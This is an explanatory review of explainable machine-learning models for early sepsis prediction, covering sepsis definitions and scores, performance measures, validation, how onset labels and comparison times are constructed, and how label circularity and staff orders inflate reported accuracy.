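# Explainable AI for early sepsis prediction: what published models have shown and how well they have been validated

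## What sepsis is and how a prediction model is built and judged

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection, whether in the lungs, urinary tract, abdomen or elsewhere, damages its own tissues. Signs can include falling blood pressure, failing kidneys, poor oxygenation and confusion. Doctors try to start treatment early, using antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Since hospitals moved to electronic records, researchers have trained computer models to estimate, often hour by hour, which patients are about to develop sepsis. An explainable model also shows which measurements raised or lowered each estimate, so a nurse can see, for example, that a rising heart rate and a falling platelet count triggered an alarm.

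Sepsis contributes to millions of deaths a year, though estimates depend heavily on how cases are counted. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths worldwide. Newborns in their first 28 days made up about 5.4 million of the cases and nearly a million of the deaths. The pandemic explains much of the 2021 death toll. The 2019 estimate was 14.1 million deaths, and *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* attributes 7.89 million of the 2021 sepsis deaths to COVID-19. *Challenges of assessing the burden of sepsis* summarises an older, still widely quoted estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths for 2017. The newer study uses a more inclusive definition, under which the world already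 had 136 million cases in 1990, so the two estimates do not show that cases tripled in four years. Both sets of figures come from statistical models fitted to death certificates and hospital records.

### Why sepsis is hard to recognise

*Sepsis Definitions*, a review of the competing criteria, quotes the experts behind the current definition as conceding that no sign, scan or laboratory value can "uniquely identify a septic patient". Fever, a fast pulse, fast breathing and a high white cell count are signs of inflammation that also appear after burns, injuries and major surgery.

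Doctors cannot always confirm sepsis by finding a pathogen. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline, that doctors identify a pathogen in roughly 60–70% of patients with sepsis and that blood cultures are positive in only 10–20%. Some 10–30% of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial illness.

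Even fever is an unreliable sign of sepsis. In *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026) studied 29,647 adults who arrived with sepsis at 67 Michigan hospitals. More than half reported having had fever or chills before arrival, but only 23% had a temperature above 38 °C in their first two hours in the hospital.

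### What the evidence says about delayed antibiotics

The case for prediction rests on the belief that earlier treatment saves lives, and papers about prediction models tend to cite large effects. Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, write that the risk of death rises by 4–7% with each hour of delay in giving antibiotics. The guideline by Prescott and colleagues is much more cautious. They recommend antibiotics within an hour for patients with septic shock (sepsis with circulatory failure) or probable sepsis, and allow up to three hours for possible sepsis without shock. They rate the certainty of the evidence for all these limits as very low.

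Most of that evidence is observational, from one pooled analysis of 42 studies (190,896 patients) and two later ones. On average, patients who got antibiotics early died less often, but the margins of error included no difference. Two randomised trials did not find a clear benefit. In one trial of 872 emergency patients, the treated group received antibiotics 73 minutes sooner, and the risk ratio for death was 0.81 (95% interval 0.48 to 1.39). In the other, ambulance crews gave antibiotics 96 minutes earlier than the hospital did, and the ratio was 0.95 (0.74 to 1.24). These intervals are too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The trials also enrolled few patients in shock, the group for whom the observational link is strongest.

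The observational studies are hard to interpret because patients who wait for antibiotics differ from those who do not. Someone with fever is diagnosed quickly, while someone with vomiting and stomach pain may wait and may also be sicker in ways the record does not capture. Conlon and colleagues tried to account for this by having trained staff extract each patient's symptoms from the clinical notes. Fever was associated with faster treatment, and stomach and bowel symptoms with slower treatment. After adjustment for symptoms, severity and chronic disease, 18.9% of patients with timely antibiotics died within 30 days, compared with 21.0% of those with delayed antibiotics.

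Among patients who arrived with low blood pressure, the difference was under one percentage point and could have been due to chance. Conlon and colleagues suspect that their three-hour cut-off explains the small difference, since most of these patients got antibiotics fairly soon either way. When they analysed time to antibiotics as a continuous variable, the risk of death rose steeply over the first six hours.

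So the link remained after one serious attempt to explain it away, though unmeasured differences could still account for some or all of it. Among patients with normal blood pressure, the typical delayed patient waited 7.8 hours and the typical timely one 2.4, and the two groups differed by about two deaths per hundred patients. Any benefit from a model that brings treatment forward by only one hour would probably be smaller. These patients also had sepsis when they arrived at hospital, whereas many prediction models are meant for people who develop it later, in intensive care.

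### The older scores and the two definitions

The criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS, date from the early 1990s. *Sepsis in the burn patient* sets out the four signs:

- a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low carbon dioxide level in the blood
- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature white cells

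A patient who meets any two of these criteria has SIRS. Under Sepsis-2, the definition that *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records* dates to 2001, SIRS caused by infection is sepsis, and sepsis with organ dysfunction is "severe sepsis". The definition of sepsis is easy to meet. For example, a person with influenza, a temperature of 39 °C and a pulse of 100 meets it.

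Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition, requires suspected infection plus an acute rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Machado, Assunção and colleagues (2016) explain in *Getting a consensus* that the definition drops the requirement for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) and abolishes "severe sepsis", on the view that all sepsis is severe. The SOFA score, which *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* traces to a 1994 meeting in Versailles, gives each of six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24.

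The Sepsis-3 task force drew on 1.3 million hospital encounters in Pennsylvania, of which 148,907 involved suspected infection. According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, it chose SOFA because the score predicted deaths among patients already in intensive care better than SIRS did and was simpler than an equally good alternative. SOFA points rise only once organs are failing, so a model trained on Sepsis-3 labels learns to predict recorded organ failure in patients whom somebody suspected of infection. Sepsis-2 labels mark a milder and much more common event, so the scores of models trained on the two definitions are not comparable.

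SOFA requires laboratory results, so the same task force proposed a bedside version, quick SOFA (qSOFA), based only on fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. Hospitals also use general early warning scores, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS, now NEWS2) and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which add up points for abnormal vital signs to detect deterioration from any cause. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison on 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2 flagged 73.1% of the patients with sepsis and qSOFA only 23.1%. They recommend NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA as a single screening tool, but add that no ideal tool exists. They make no recommendation on artificial intelligence and call for comparative studies.

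### From a hospital record to an alarm

A patient's electronic record is a list of time-stamped entries, such as a heart rate at 14:00, a temperature at 14:10, and a lactate result from blood drawn that morning. Developers commonly turn the list into a grid with one row per hour and one column per variable. Most rows contain vital signs, but few contain laboratory values because staff may draw blood only once or twice a day. Developers usually fill these gaps by carrying the last result forward or inserting an estimate. The pattern of missing values also carries information, which researchers call informative missingness. For example, a doctor who orders a lactate test at three in the morning probably already suspects a problem, and a model can use the existence of the order as easily as the result.

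Each row then needs a label, typically 1 if sepsis onset follows within a chosen number of hours, called the prediction horizon, and 0 otherwise. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) gives 4 to 24 hours as the usual range. Nobody observes the true moment of onset, so developers assign an onset time using a rule based on treatment orders and SOFA points.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs, each between 0 and 1, are as close as possible to the labels. Logistic regression, the simplest common method, multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees are more flexible. They combine many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the heart rate above 105?), and each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Recurrent neural networks process the rows in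 order and carry a numerical summary from hour to hour. Any of these models can update its risk estimate whenever new data arrive, and staff get an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold.

A person can inspect the weights of a small logistic regression but can't follow several hundred trees or the many thousands of weights in a network, so developers add explanations. The usual kind is a feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input variables, showing, for example, how much of a patient's predicted risk comes from heart rate and how much from lactate. Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation are two ways to compute this division. Attributions are meant to help clinicians decide whether an alarm warrants a search for infection, and to help developers catch a model that relies on something like the fact that a lactate test was ordered at three in the morning.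 However, an attribution only describes how the model computed its output. A large share for platelets means that the platelet count moved the output, but the alarm may still be wrong.

Most published models use records from a few public databases. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) holds detailed intensive-care records from a single hospital in Boston. The eICU Collaborative Research Database pools records from intensive-care units across the United States. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* also lists two European collections, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb, and the dataset of the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge, a competition that gave every team the same sepsis labels and scoring rule. Intensive-care staff measure vital signs at least hourly, but staff on ordinary wards measure them much less often, so a model that depends on frequent measurements may have little data to use there.

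### Measures of performance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model.

If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, it raises an alarm for 56 of those 70 and for 93 of the other 930. If only 20 have sepsis, it raises an alarm for 16 of them and for 98 of the other 980.

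| | 70 septic patients in 1,000 | 20 septic patients in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 56 | 16 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 14% |

The model is the same in both columns, but in the second group six out of seven alarms are false. The share of false alarms can be even higher with real tools. In the ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues cite, NEWS2 had a specificity of 81.6% but a positive predictive value of 6.5%, or about 14 false alarms for every true one. Those figures imply that fewer than 2 in 100 of the patients had sepsis.

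Sensitivity and specificity also change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that a 2025 revision of SOFA had an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting death, compared with 0.77 for the original. The revision would therefore correctly rank about 79 of 100 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and the original about 77.

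The AUROC does not depend on how rare sepsis is, because it compares one case with one non-case. The model in the table could therefore have the same AUROC in both columns. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, changes with how common sepsis is. The curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold moves. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, which is 0.07 in the first column and 0.02 in the second. An AUPRC of 0.20 would be about three times that level in the first group and ten times in the second, so an AUPRC means little without the share of cases.

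AUROC and AUPRC don't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which sepsis occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will develop sepsis. Halving every predicted risk would not change the ranking of patients, so AUROC and AUPRC would stay the same, but an alarm set to sound at 20% would no longer sound for patients whose original risk was between 20% and 40%.

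Zhang and colleagues pooled 98 models from 36 emergency-department studies and found an AUROC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 85%. The older scores had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.74. The models very likely rank patients better than the scores do, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Only 19 of the studies predicted the onset of sepsis, and most of the others predicted death or shock. The AUROCs for onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and models whose labels came from diagnosis codes had the highest average, 0.93, possibly because those labels are easier to predict. Because sepsis is rare, a model with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would still raise mostly false alarms, about 147 compared with 15 true ones if 20 of 1,000 patients were septic.

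### Kinds of validation

A flexible model can score almost perfectly on the patients it was trained on by fitting their peculiarities. In internal validation, developers guard against this by holding back some patients from the same hospitals, often about a fifth, and testing the model on them. A good result shows that the model has found patterns that hold beyond its training patients. The test cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of local practice, such as when one hospital's doctors order a lactate test, because the held-out patients were treated under the same practices.

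In temporal validation, the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients but from a later period. This shows whether the model stays accurate as equipment, treatment rules and the mix of patients change, which a random split does not test.

External validation tests a model on data from hospitals that supplied no training data, and it is the first real test of whether the model works elsewhere. A common example is training on MIMIC and testing on eICU, provided no hospital contributed to both. This is a fairly easy test because both databases describe American intensive care, so success is only weak evidence that the model will work on a general ward or in another country. An external test measures accuracy at the hospitals tested, and confidence that the model will work at another hospital grows with their number and variety.

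These tests can all be run on old records, which are tidier than live ones. A blood result may be recorded under the time the sample was taken, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later, so a retrospective test can give the model information that nobody had at the time. In prospective testing, the model runs on current patients as their data arrive, often silently, with the alarms hidden from staff. A silent test measures accuracy under working conditions. Accuracy is harder to judge once staff can see the alarms, because if a nurse responds and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm counts as false even though the response may have prevented it.

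A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether alarms help patients, because chance decides which patients or wards get them and other differences even out on average. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial of 60,055 patients that introduced an electronic qSOFA alert in stages, in random order. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% (adjusted risk ratio 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93), even though qSOFA is the least sensitive of the common screening tools. Staff education and feedback were introduced with the alert, so the trial cannot separate their effects from the alert's. Patients without sepsis also benefited, which suggests that staff were responding to deterioration in general.

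## How the sepsis label and the test are constructed

Developers train and test sepsis models against an onset time that they calculate from the hospital record. They have to choose how to carry out each of several steps in that calculation, and later how to compare septic patients with patients who never had sepsis. These choices precede any training and can change a model's AUROC as much as switching algorithms does.

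### A Sepsis-3 label for one patient

In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) defined sepsis by two criteria, suspected infection and a SOFA rise of at least two points. In a companion paper, *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) turned "suspected infection" into a rule for electronic records. The rule requires antibiotics and a culture of blood, urine or another body fluid. If the culture comes first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. If the antibiotics come first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. The time of suspected infection is the earlier of the two events.

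The search for organ failure covers a window from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it. Seymour and colleagues chose a wide window because organs can begin to fail before, during or after the moment staff recognise an infection, and because hospitals differ in how they document and report results. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, a study on MIMIC data, describes a common last step, in which a program compares each hour's SOFA score with the score at the start of the window and marks the first hour that is at least two points higher as sepsis onset.

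In this invented example, a patient enters intensive care at 08:00 on a Monday after bowel surgery. On Wednesday, a nurse draws blood for a culture at 14:00, and the patient gets a first dose of antibiotics at 20:00. The six-hour gap is well within the 72-hour limit, so the time of suspected infection is Wednesday 14:00 and the window runs from Monday 14:00 to Thursday 14:00. The patient's SOFA points change only at the times shown here.

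| | Monday 14:00 | Wednesday 18:00 | Wednesday 23:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (blood oxygen relative to inhaled oxygen, mm Hg) | 350: 1 point | 350: 1 point | 280: 2 points |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per microlitre) | 180: 0 points | 140: 1 point | 140: 1 point |
| Liver, circulation, brain, kidneys | normal: 0 points | normal: 0 points | normal: 0 points |
| SOFA total | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total first reaches two points above its starting value at 23:00 on Wednesday, so that hour is sepsis onset. With a prediction horizon of six hours, a developer labels the hours from 17:00 to 22:00 as 1 and all earlier hours as 0. An alarm at 17:00 then counts as a correct prediction six hours ahead, although somebody had already suspected an infection three hours earlier. If the doctors had waited until Saturday evening to give antibiotics, more than 72 hours after the culture, the same decline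 in lung function and platelet count would not have been labeled as sepsis.

### How studies alter the rules

The Sepsis-3 criteria say who has sepsis, and their authors did not design them to fix the hour at which it starts. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review, point out that developers have therefore adapted the criteria in various ways. Three such adaptations would move the invented patient's onset:

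- Singer and colleagues allow a starting SOFA score of zero for anyone without known organ disease. On that assumption the patient reaches two points at 18:00, five hours earlier.
- *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* puts onset at the time of suspected infection, which is 14:00. It also accepts qSOFA in place of SOFA outside intensive care, and looks for a score of at least two instead of a rise.
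- *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* uses the earlier of suspected infection and organ failure, which is again 14:00. It narrows the window to 24 hours before and 12 hours after, and drops any patient whose antibiotics stop within 72 hours.

An alarm at 16:00 would be seven hours early under the first calculation and two hours late under the last two rules.

In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of onset rule affects scores. Using an older release of MIMIC, they trained three kinds of model: boosted trees, a recurrent neural network and a survival regression (which models the time until an event). They trained each one with onset at the SOFA rise, at suspected infection, and at whichever came first. The number of septic admissions in the database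 ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the rule. The boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.87 with onset at suspected infection and 0.83 with either of the other rules. The survival regression was the weakest of the three models, but it scored 0.84 with onset at suspected infection, so it would look better than the boosted trees if a reader compared that score with one from a paper that used either of the other rules.

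Much of the difference came from which patients were excluded. Cohen and colleagues left out patients who became septic in their first four hours, and the whichever-came-first rule excludes more of these patients than the other rules do. When they applied that rule's exclusions to all three definitions, the gap between the easiest and hardest definitions shrank from about 0.06 to about 0.01 for the neural network and the survival regression, and from 0.04 to 0.02 for the boosted trees. The width of the SOFA window made little difference.

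Larger changes of definition have larger effects. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one commercial model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored it against three definitions. Its AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. It was 0.94 for a definition based on the US government's hospital-quality measure and 0.85 for one that US public-health officials use for surveillance. The AUPRC was instead highest for Sepsis-3, at 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the quality measure. But AUPRC tends to be higher for more common labels, and Sepsis-3 was the most common of the three, at 2.9% of visits compared with 1.2% for the quality measure. The model's AUPRC was about 8 times that of random guessing for Sepsis-3 and about 13 times for the quality measure.

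Studies that use the same database and the same nominal definition of sepsis can still label different patients as septic. Two studies in the review by Moor and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 to the same release of MIMIC, and one counted 1,840 septic patients and the other 570. Their inclusion criteria explain some of the difference, but hardly any of the reviewed studies published their labeling code, so nobody can trace the rest. The 2025 revision of SOFA will add more variation, because developers who adopt it will get different onset times from the same records. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, a study of 516 emergency patients in Chongqing, tests the revision beside the original SOFA and keeps the 72-hour and 24-hour rules.

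### Choosing a comparison time for patients without sepsis

A test also needs hours of data from patients without sepsis, who have no onset time. If a developer uses each patient's whole stay, the record ends at discharge, when the patient is usually well enough to leave. The model then has to distinguish patients close to organ failure from patients about to go home.

A group at Duke University made this mistake and corrected it within months. In *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (2017), they kept the records of patients without sepsis up to discharge and measured how many hours "in advance of sepsis/discharge" their neural network could tell the groups apart. In a second paper, *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) called that task too easy. They matched each septic patient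 with four others who had similar stays and admission characteristics, and gave each of the four a comparison time partway through the stay. Moor and colleagues compared the two papers and described the resulting fall in performance as drastic, even though the second model was more elaborate.

This step is called onset matching, and Moor and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. Suppose the invented patient, whose onset came 63 hours after admission, stays for a total of 252 hours, and a patient without sepsis stays for 100 hours.

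| Method | Comparison time for the patient without sepsis |
|---|---|
| None | Hour 100, at discharge |
| Absolute: the same number of hours after admission | Hour 63 |
| Relative: the same fraction of the stay | Hour 25 |
| Random | Any hour, often with the last few ruled out |

Futoma and colleagues used relative matching. This keeps the comparison times away from discharge, but if septic patients stay longer than others, it also places those times earlier after admission. A model could then score well by learning how long each patient has been in the unit. Futoma and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing patients with similar lengths of stay. Absolute matching removes it more directly, and Moor and colleagues recommend it for that reason, though it can only use comparison patients who stayed at least until the hour when the matched patient's sepsis began. Random matching also makes the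 two groups differ in timing, though less obviously, because sepsis onsets cluster soon after admission while random times spread over the whole stay.

Some designs fit none of the three. The general-ward study sets its comparison time six hours before either the midpoint of the stay or hour 12, whichever is later. Most of the studies that Moor and colleagues reviewed did not report how they chose this time, so a reader cannot tell whether a high AUROC in those studies reflects a good model or an easy comparison.

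### Three ways to score the same predictions

Most models produce a new risk estimate every hour, and researchers have to reduce this series to something they can count as right or wrong. In a fixed-horizon evaluation, they use one estimate per patient, from a set number of hours before onset. For the invented patient and a six-hour horizon, this is the estimate at 17:00 on Wednesday. The method shows how early a model can separate the groups, but choosing the estimate requires knowing the onset time, which a nurse on duty at 17:00 would not know.

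A peak-score evaluation uses the model's highest risk estimate at any time before onset, or at any time in the stay for a patient without sepsis. This resembles an alarm that sounds once, when the risk crosses a threshold. But it also counts alarms that come far too early as successes, such as one on Monday morning, two and a half days before the invented patient's onset. To avoid this, Futoma and colleagues' "real-time" test counted an alarm as correct only if it came within the 48 hours before sepsis.

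A second flaw is that longer records tend to have higher maximums purely by chance. Records of septic patients stop at onset, while the others continue until discharge, so patients without sepsis can have higher maximums just because they were observed for longer.

Continuous evaluation keeps every hourly estimate and labels each one separately. The invented patient contributes 63 hours, of which the last six count as positive, and every hour of a patient without sepsis counts as negative. This tests whether an alarm at a given hour means sepsis within the next six hours, which is what a nurse needs to know. Researchers must also choose, again arbitrarily, how many hours before onset an alarm counts as correct. The PhysioNet Challenge extended this approach with a utility score that gave more credit to some hours than to others.

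The choice between peak-score and continuous evaluation affects positive predictive value as well as AUROC. With peak-score evaluation, positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis at some point, while with continuous evaluation it is the share of alarms followed by sepsis within the prediction horizon. A hospital that picks a model based on the peak-score value may get more false alarms than it expects.

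### One model in Boston and Berlin

Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested how much these choices matter by holding the model constant. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) uses a temporal convolutional network, a neural network that slides filters along a time series and, at each hour, draws only on data up to that hour. The researchers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, the newer release of the Boston database, with 67,056 intensive-care stays. The network takes 48 changing measurements, four fixed ones such as age, and a marker for each showing whether its value is missing. It outputs the risk of sepsis onset in the next six hours.

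They then applied the network, without retraining, to 40,132 adult stays in eight intensive-care units at Charité in Berlin between 2012 and 2021. Of these, 4,134 (10.3%) met their sepsis criteria, compared with 5.6% in Boston. Under continuous evaluation without onset matching, the AUROC was 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin. In Berlin, fixed-horizon evaluation gave an AUROC of 0.61, and peak scores gave about the same AUROC as continuous evaluation. In Boston, the AUROC was slightly higher under fixed-horizon evaluation than under continuous evaluation, and lowest with peak scores.

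Onset matching, here by hours since admission, moved the numbers again:

| Evaluation | Change in AUROC with matching, Boston | Change in AUROC with matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 6 hours | −0.06 | Very small |
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | −0.14 | Very small |
| Peak score, whole stay | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The Boston column supports Futoma and colleagues. The network's risk estimates for patients without sepsis fell markedly as discharge approached. The fixed-horizon test used almost only those last hours, which inflated the network's score. In Berlin, the unmatched fixed-horizon scores were also higher at most horizons, though not at six hours. Peak scores moved in the opposite direction, as expected if long records produce high maxima by chance.

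The fall from 0.84 to 0.67 is probably partly a failure to transfer, but the label also changed. The Berlin data contained no microbiology results, so the researchers could not use cultures to identify suspected infections. Instead, they treated an infection as suspected when a patient got antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for at least three days, and dated the suspicion to the first dose. In the Boston data, about a quarter of the septic patients had less than three days of antibiotics. The Berlin rule would have excluded them, including some who died or left the unit early. The patients also differed, with 43% in Berlin receiving drugs to raise blood pressure, compared with 13% in Boston. The study does not separate these causes, and the size of the fall also depends on the evaluation. With onset matching, it was 0.11 instead of 0.17.

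The researchers also extended the horizon to 100 hours as a negative control, since no model should be able to predict sepsis four days ahead. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 in Berlin but stayed well above that in Boston. The Boston result suggests that the network had partly learned to recognise generally sick patients, or the hospital's own practices, rather than impending sepsis.

The alarm rate may matter more for clinical use than any of these AUROCs. The researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases and silenced repeat alarms for four hours. A patient without sepsis still set off 0.14 alarms an hour in Berlin (more than three a day), compared with 0.06 in Boston.

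The Charité researchers favour continuous evaluation without matching, because a deployed model monitors patients until they leave. Moor and colleagues and Futoma and colleagues would object that this credits the model for identifying patients who are ready to go home, which doctors can do unaided. The unmatched figure describes performance in the average hour in the unit, while the matched figure describes performance in the hours when a doctor might be in doubt. The matched figure is therefore more informative about whether a model adds anything to a doctor's own assessment, and a study that reports only the unmatched figure does not establish this.

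### The circularity argument

In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the field's reasoning is circular, because developers compute the label from platelets, creatinine, bilirubin and blood pressure and then give the model the same measurements to predict it. They compare this to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw after weighing the riders with a beam balance, which already assumes that law. Using a spring scale instead would avoid the circularity.

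The objection still applies when a prediction model sees only data from before onset, because the label can depend on that data too. Cohen and colleagues restricted their training data in this way so that their models would predict the definition and not copy it. But Moor and colleagues calculate that the label can depend on data from as early as 96 hours before onset. If the SOFA rise comes at the very end of the window, the comparison value lies 72 hours earlier, and a SOFA score summarises the worst measurements of the preceding 24 hours. In the invented patient, the platelet count at 18:00 supplies one of the two points that produce an onset at 23:00. A model reading the record at 18:00 already has the data for that point and only needs to predict whether any organ's score will worsen by one more.

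Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler sketched a test for this in *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) and developed it in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023). They fit a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per variable, so each variable's effect is visible. First they look for the smallest set of variables that reproduces the label. Then they check whether the curves of all other variables are flat when that set is included. In data from 620 surgical intensive-care patients in Mannheim, bilirubin alone reproduced the liver part of the SOFA score perfectly, and the steps in its curve fell at the thresholds in the scoring table. Without bilirubin, four related measurements explained only 26% of the variation in the liver score.

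A neural network trained on all 43 variables behaved in the same way. It predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy, but without bilirubin at test time, it gave 99.7% of cases a score of zero. It had not learned to use other signs of liver trouble because bilirubin was enough to predict the score during training. A feature attribution for such a network would rank bilirubin first, and a doctor could mistake a scoring rule for a finding about disease.

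In these experiments, a model has to reproduce a score from the measurements that define it, taken at the same moment. The results show that a network will learn the definition when its inputs allow it, but not how much of a forecasting model's AUROC comes from the overlap between its inputs and the label's definition. Moor and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had measured this.

This circularity may not invalidate the models. A weather forecast uses today's temperature to predict tomorrow's, which isn't circular because tomorrow's temperature is still uncertain. Likewise, a model that uses a slightly low platelet count to correctly predict lung failure five hours later gives the doctor useful information. But its correct predictions don't show that it is forecasting sepsis and not just the next SOFA score. Moor and colleagues add a practical defence, that the first hospitals to use such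 models reported fewer deaths even though no one had dealt with the circularity. This is weak support, because deaths can fall for reasons unrelated to a model's accuracy, such as the staff education that accompanied the qSOFA alert in the trial of 60,055 patients.

It is hardly possible to separate the hours used for the label from the hours used for prediction. Moor and colleagues suspect that a strict separation would exclude most septic patients, because sepsis onset so often comes soon after admission.

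### Labels assigned by clinicians

Schamoni and colleagues proposed basing the sepsis label on the judgement of experienced doctors. Every day from 14:00, senior intensivists in a 22-bed surgical unit in Mannheim filled in a tablet questionnaire on each patient, choosing among five diagnoses that ranged from neither SIRS nor sepsis to septic shock. They had instructions to use their own judgement and not to apply the guidelines strictly. In about a year, this produced labels for 620 patients, 200 of them with sepsis.

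The doctors agreed closely with one another: on 127 patients whom two of them rated separately, agreement on sepsis versus no sepsis was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the doctors' labels and a computed Sepsis-3 label for the same days was only 0.34 on a similar scale. Either the doctors recognised something that the rule misses or they shared local habits, and it is impossible to tell which from three raters in one unit. With agreement this low, a model can predict Sepsis-3 labels well and still often differ from the judgement of the doctors who receive its alarms.

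Models trained on the doctors' labels reached an AUROC of about 0.84 four hours before onset and 0.67 at 24 hours. In Schamoni and colleagues' linear model, a higher platelet count raised the predicted risk and a higher creatinine lowered it, the opposite of the SOFA score, which gives points for low platelets and high creatinine. They suggest that abundant platelets before sepsis may intensify the inflammatory response. This explanation may be right, but they also warn that the weights of correlated measurements need careful interpretation, and 200 septic patients is a small sample for establishing a new finding.

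The labels have other limits. According to *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (2022), a follow-up study on the same unit, each early questionnaire covered the preceding 24 hours. Because onset is then known only to the day, results for "four hours before onset" are hard to interpret, since some of those patients may already have been septic. Moor and colleagues note that doctors also look at platelets and creatinine before they call a patient septic, so some circularity remains, though it is less explicit. Daily questionnaires also take up senior doctors' time, and public databases such as MIMIC do not contain them.

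Another way to avoid this circularity is to predict an outcome that the inputs cannot define, such as death, as does a pneumonia model cited by Schamoni and colleagues. However, predicting death is a different task from predicting sepsis, because many septic patients survive and many patients who die never had sepsis.

### Reading the staff's suspicion from their orders

The Sepsis-3 label combines organ dysfunction with suspected infection, which is identified by staff taking a culture and giving antibiotics. A model can therefore approximate the label by detecting signs that staff are about to take these steps or have already taken them.

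Hagmann and colleagues found an extreme case in the Mannheim data. When they included suspected infection among the inputs, it explained 98% of the variation in the Sepsis-3 label, and the curves for all the other inputs, including the SOFA score, went flat. Without it, the other inputs together explained 6%. This result is partly specific to the unit, where nearly all patients were so ill that only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below two. The organ-dysfunction criterion therefore excluded almost none of them. But many intensive care patients are this ill, and wherever most already have two SOFA points, a label that accepts any score of two or more depends largely on whether a doctor suspected an infection.

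Many model inputs carry the same information as "suspected infection", even though few developers would feed that to a model directly. The network of Futoma and colleagues takes as input when patients received each of eight drug classes, including antibiotics, and which blood tests staff have run in the past hour. They added the test markers to make use of informative missingness, and performance improved slightly. The Charité network has similar markers. In the invented patient, the antibiotics start at 20:00 and the computed onset is 23:00, so a model that only responded to antibiotics would be credited with a three-hour warning.

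This kind of information does help predict sepsis, but the doctor who ordered the test already has it. Dutta and colleagues' results suggest how much a model can depend on it. Their model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use to check for sepsis.

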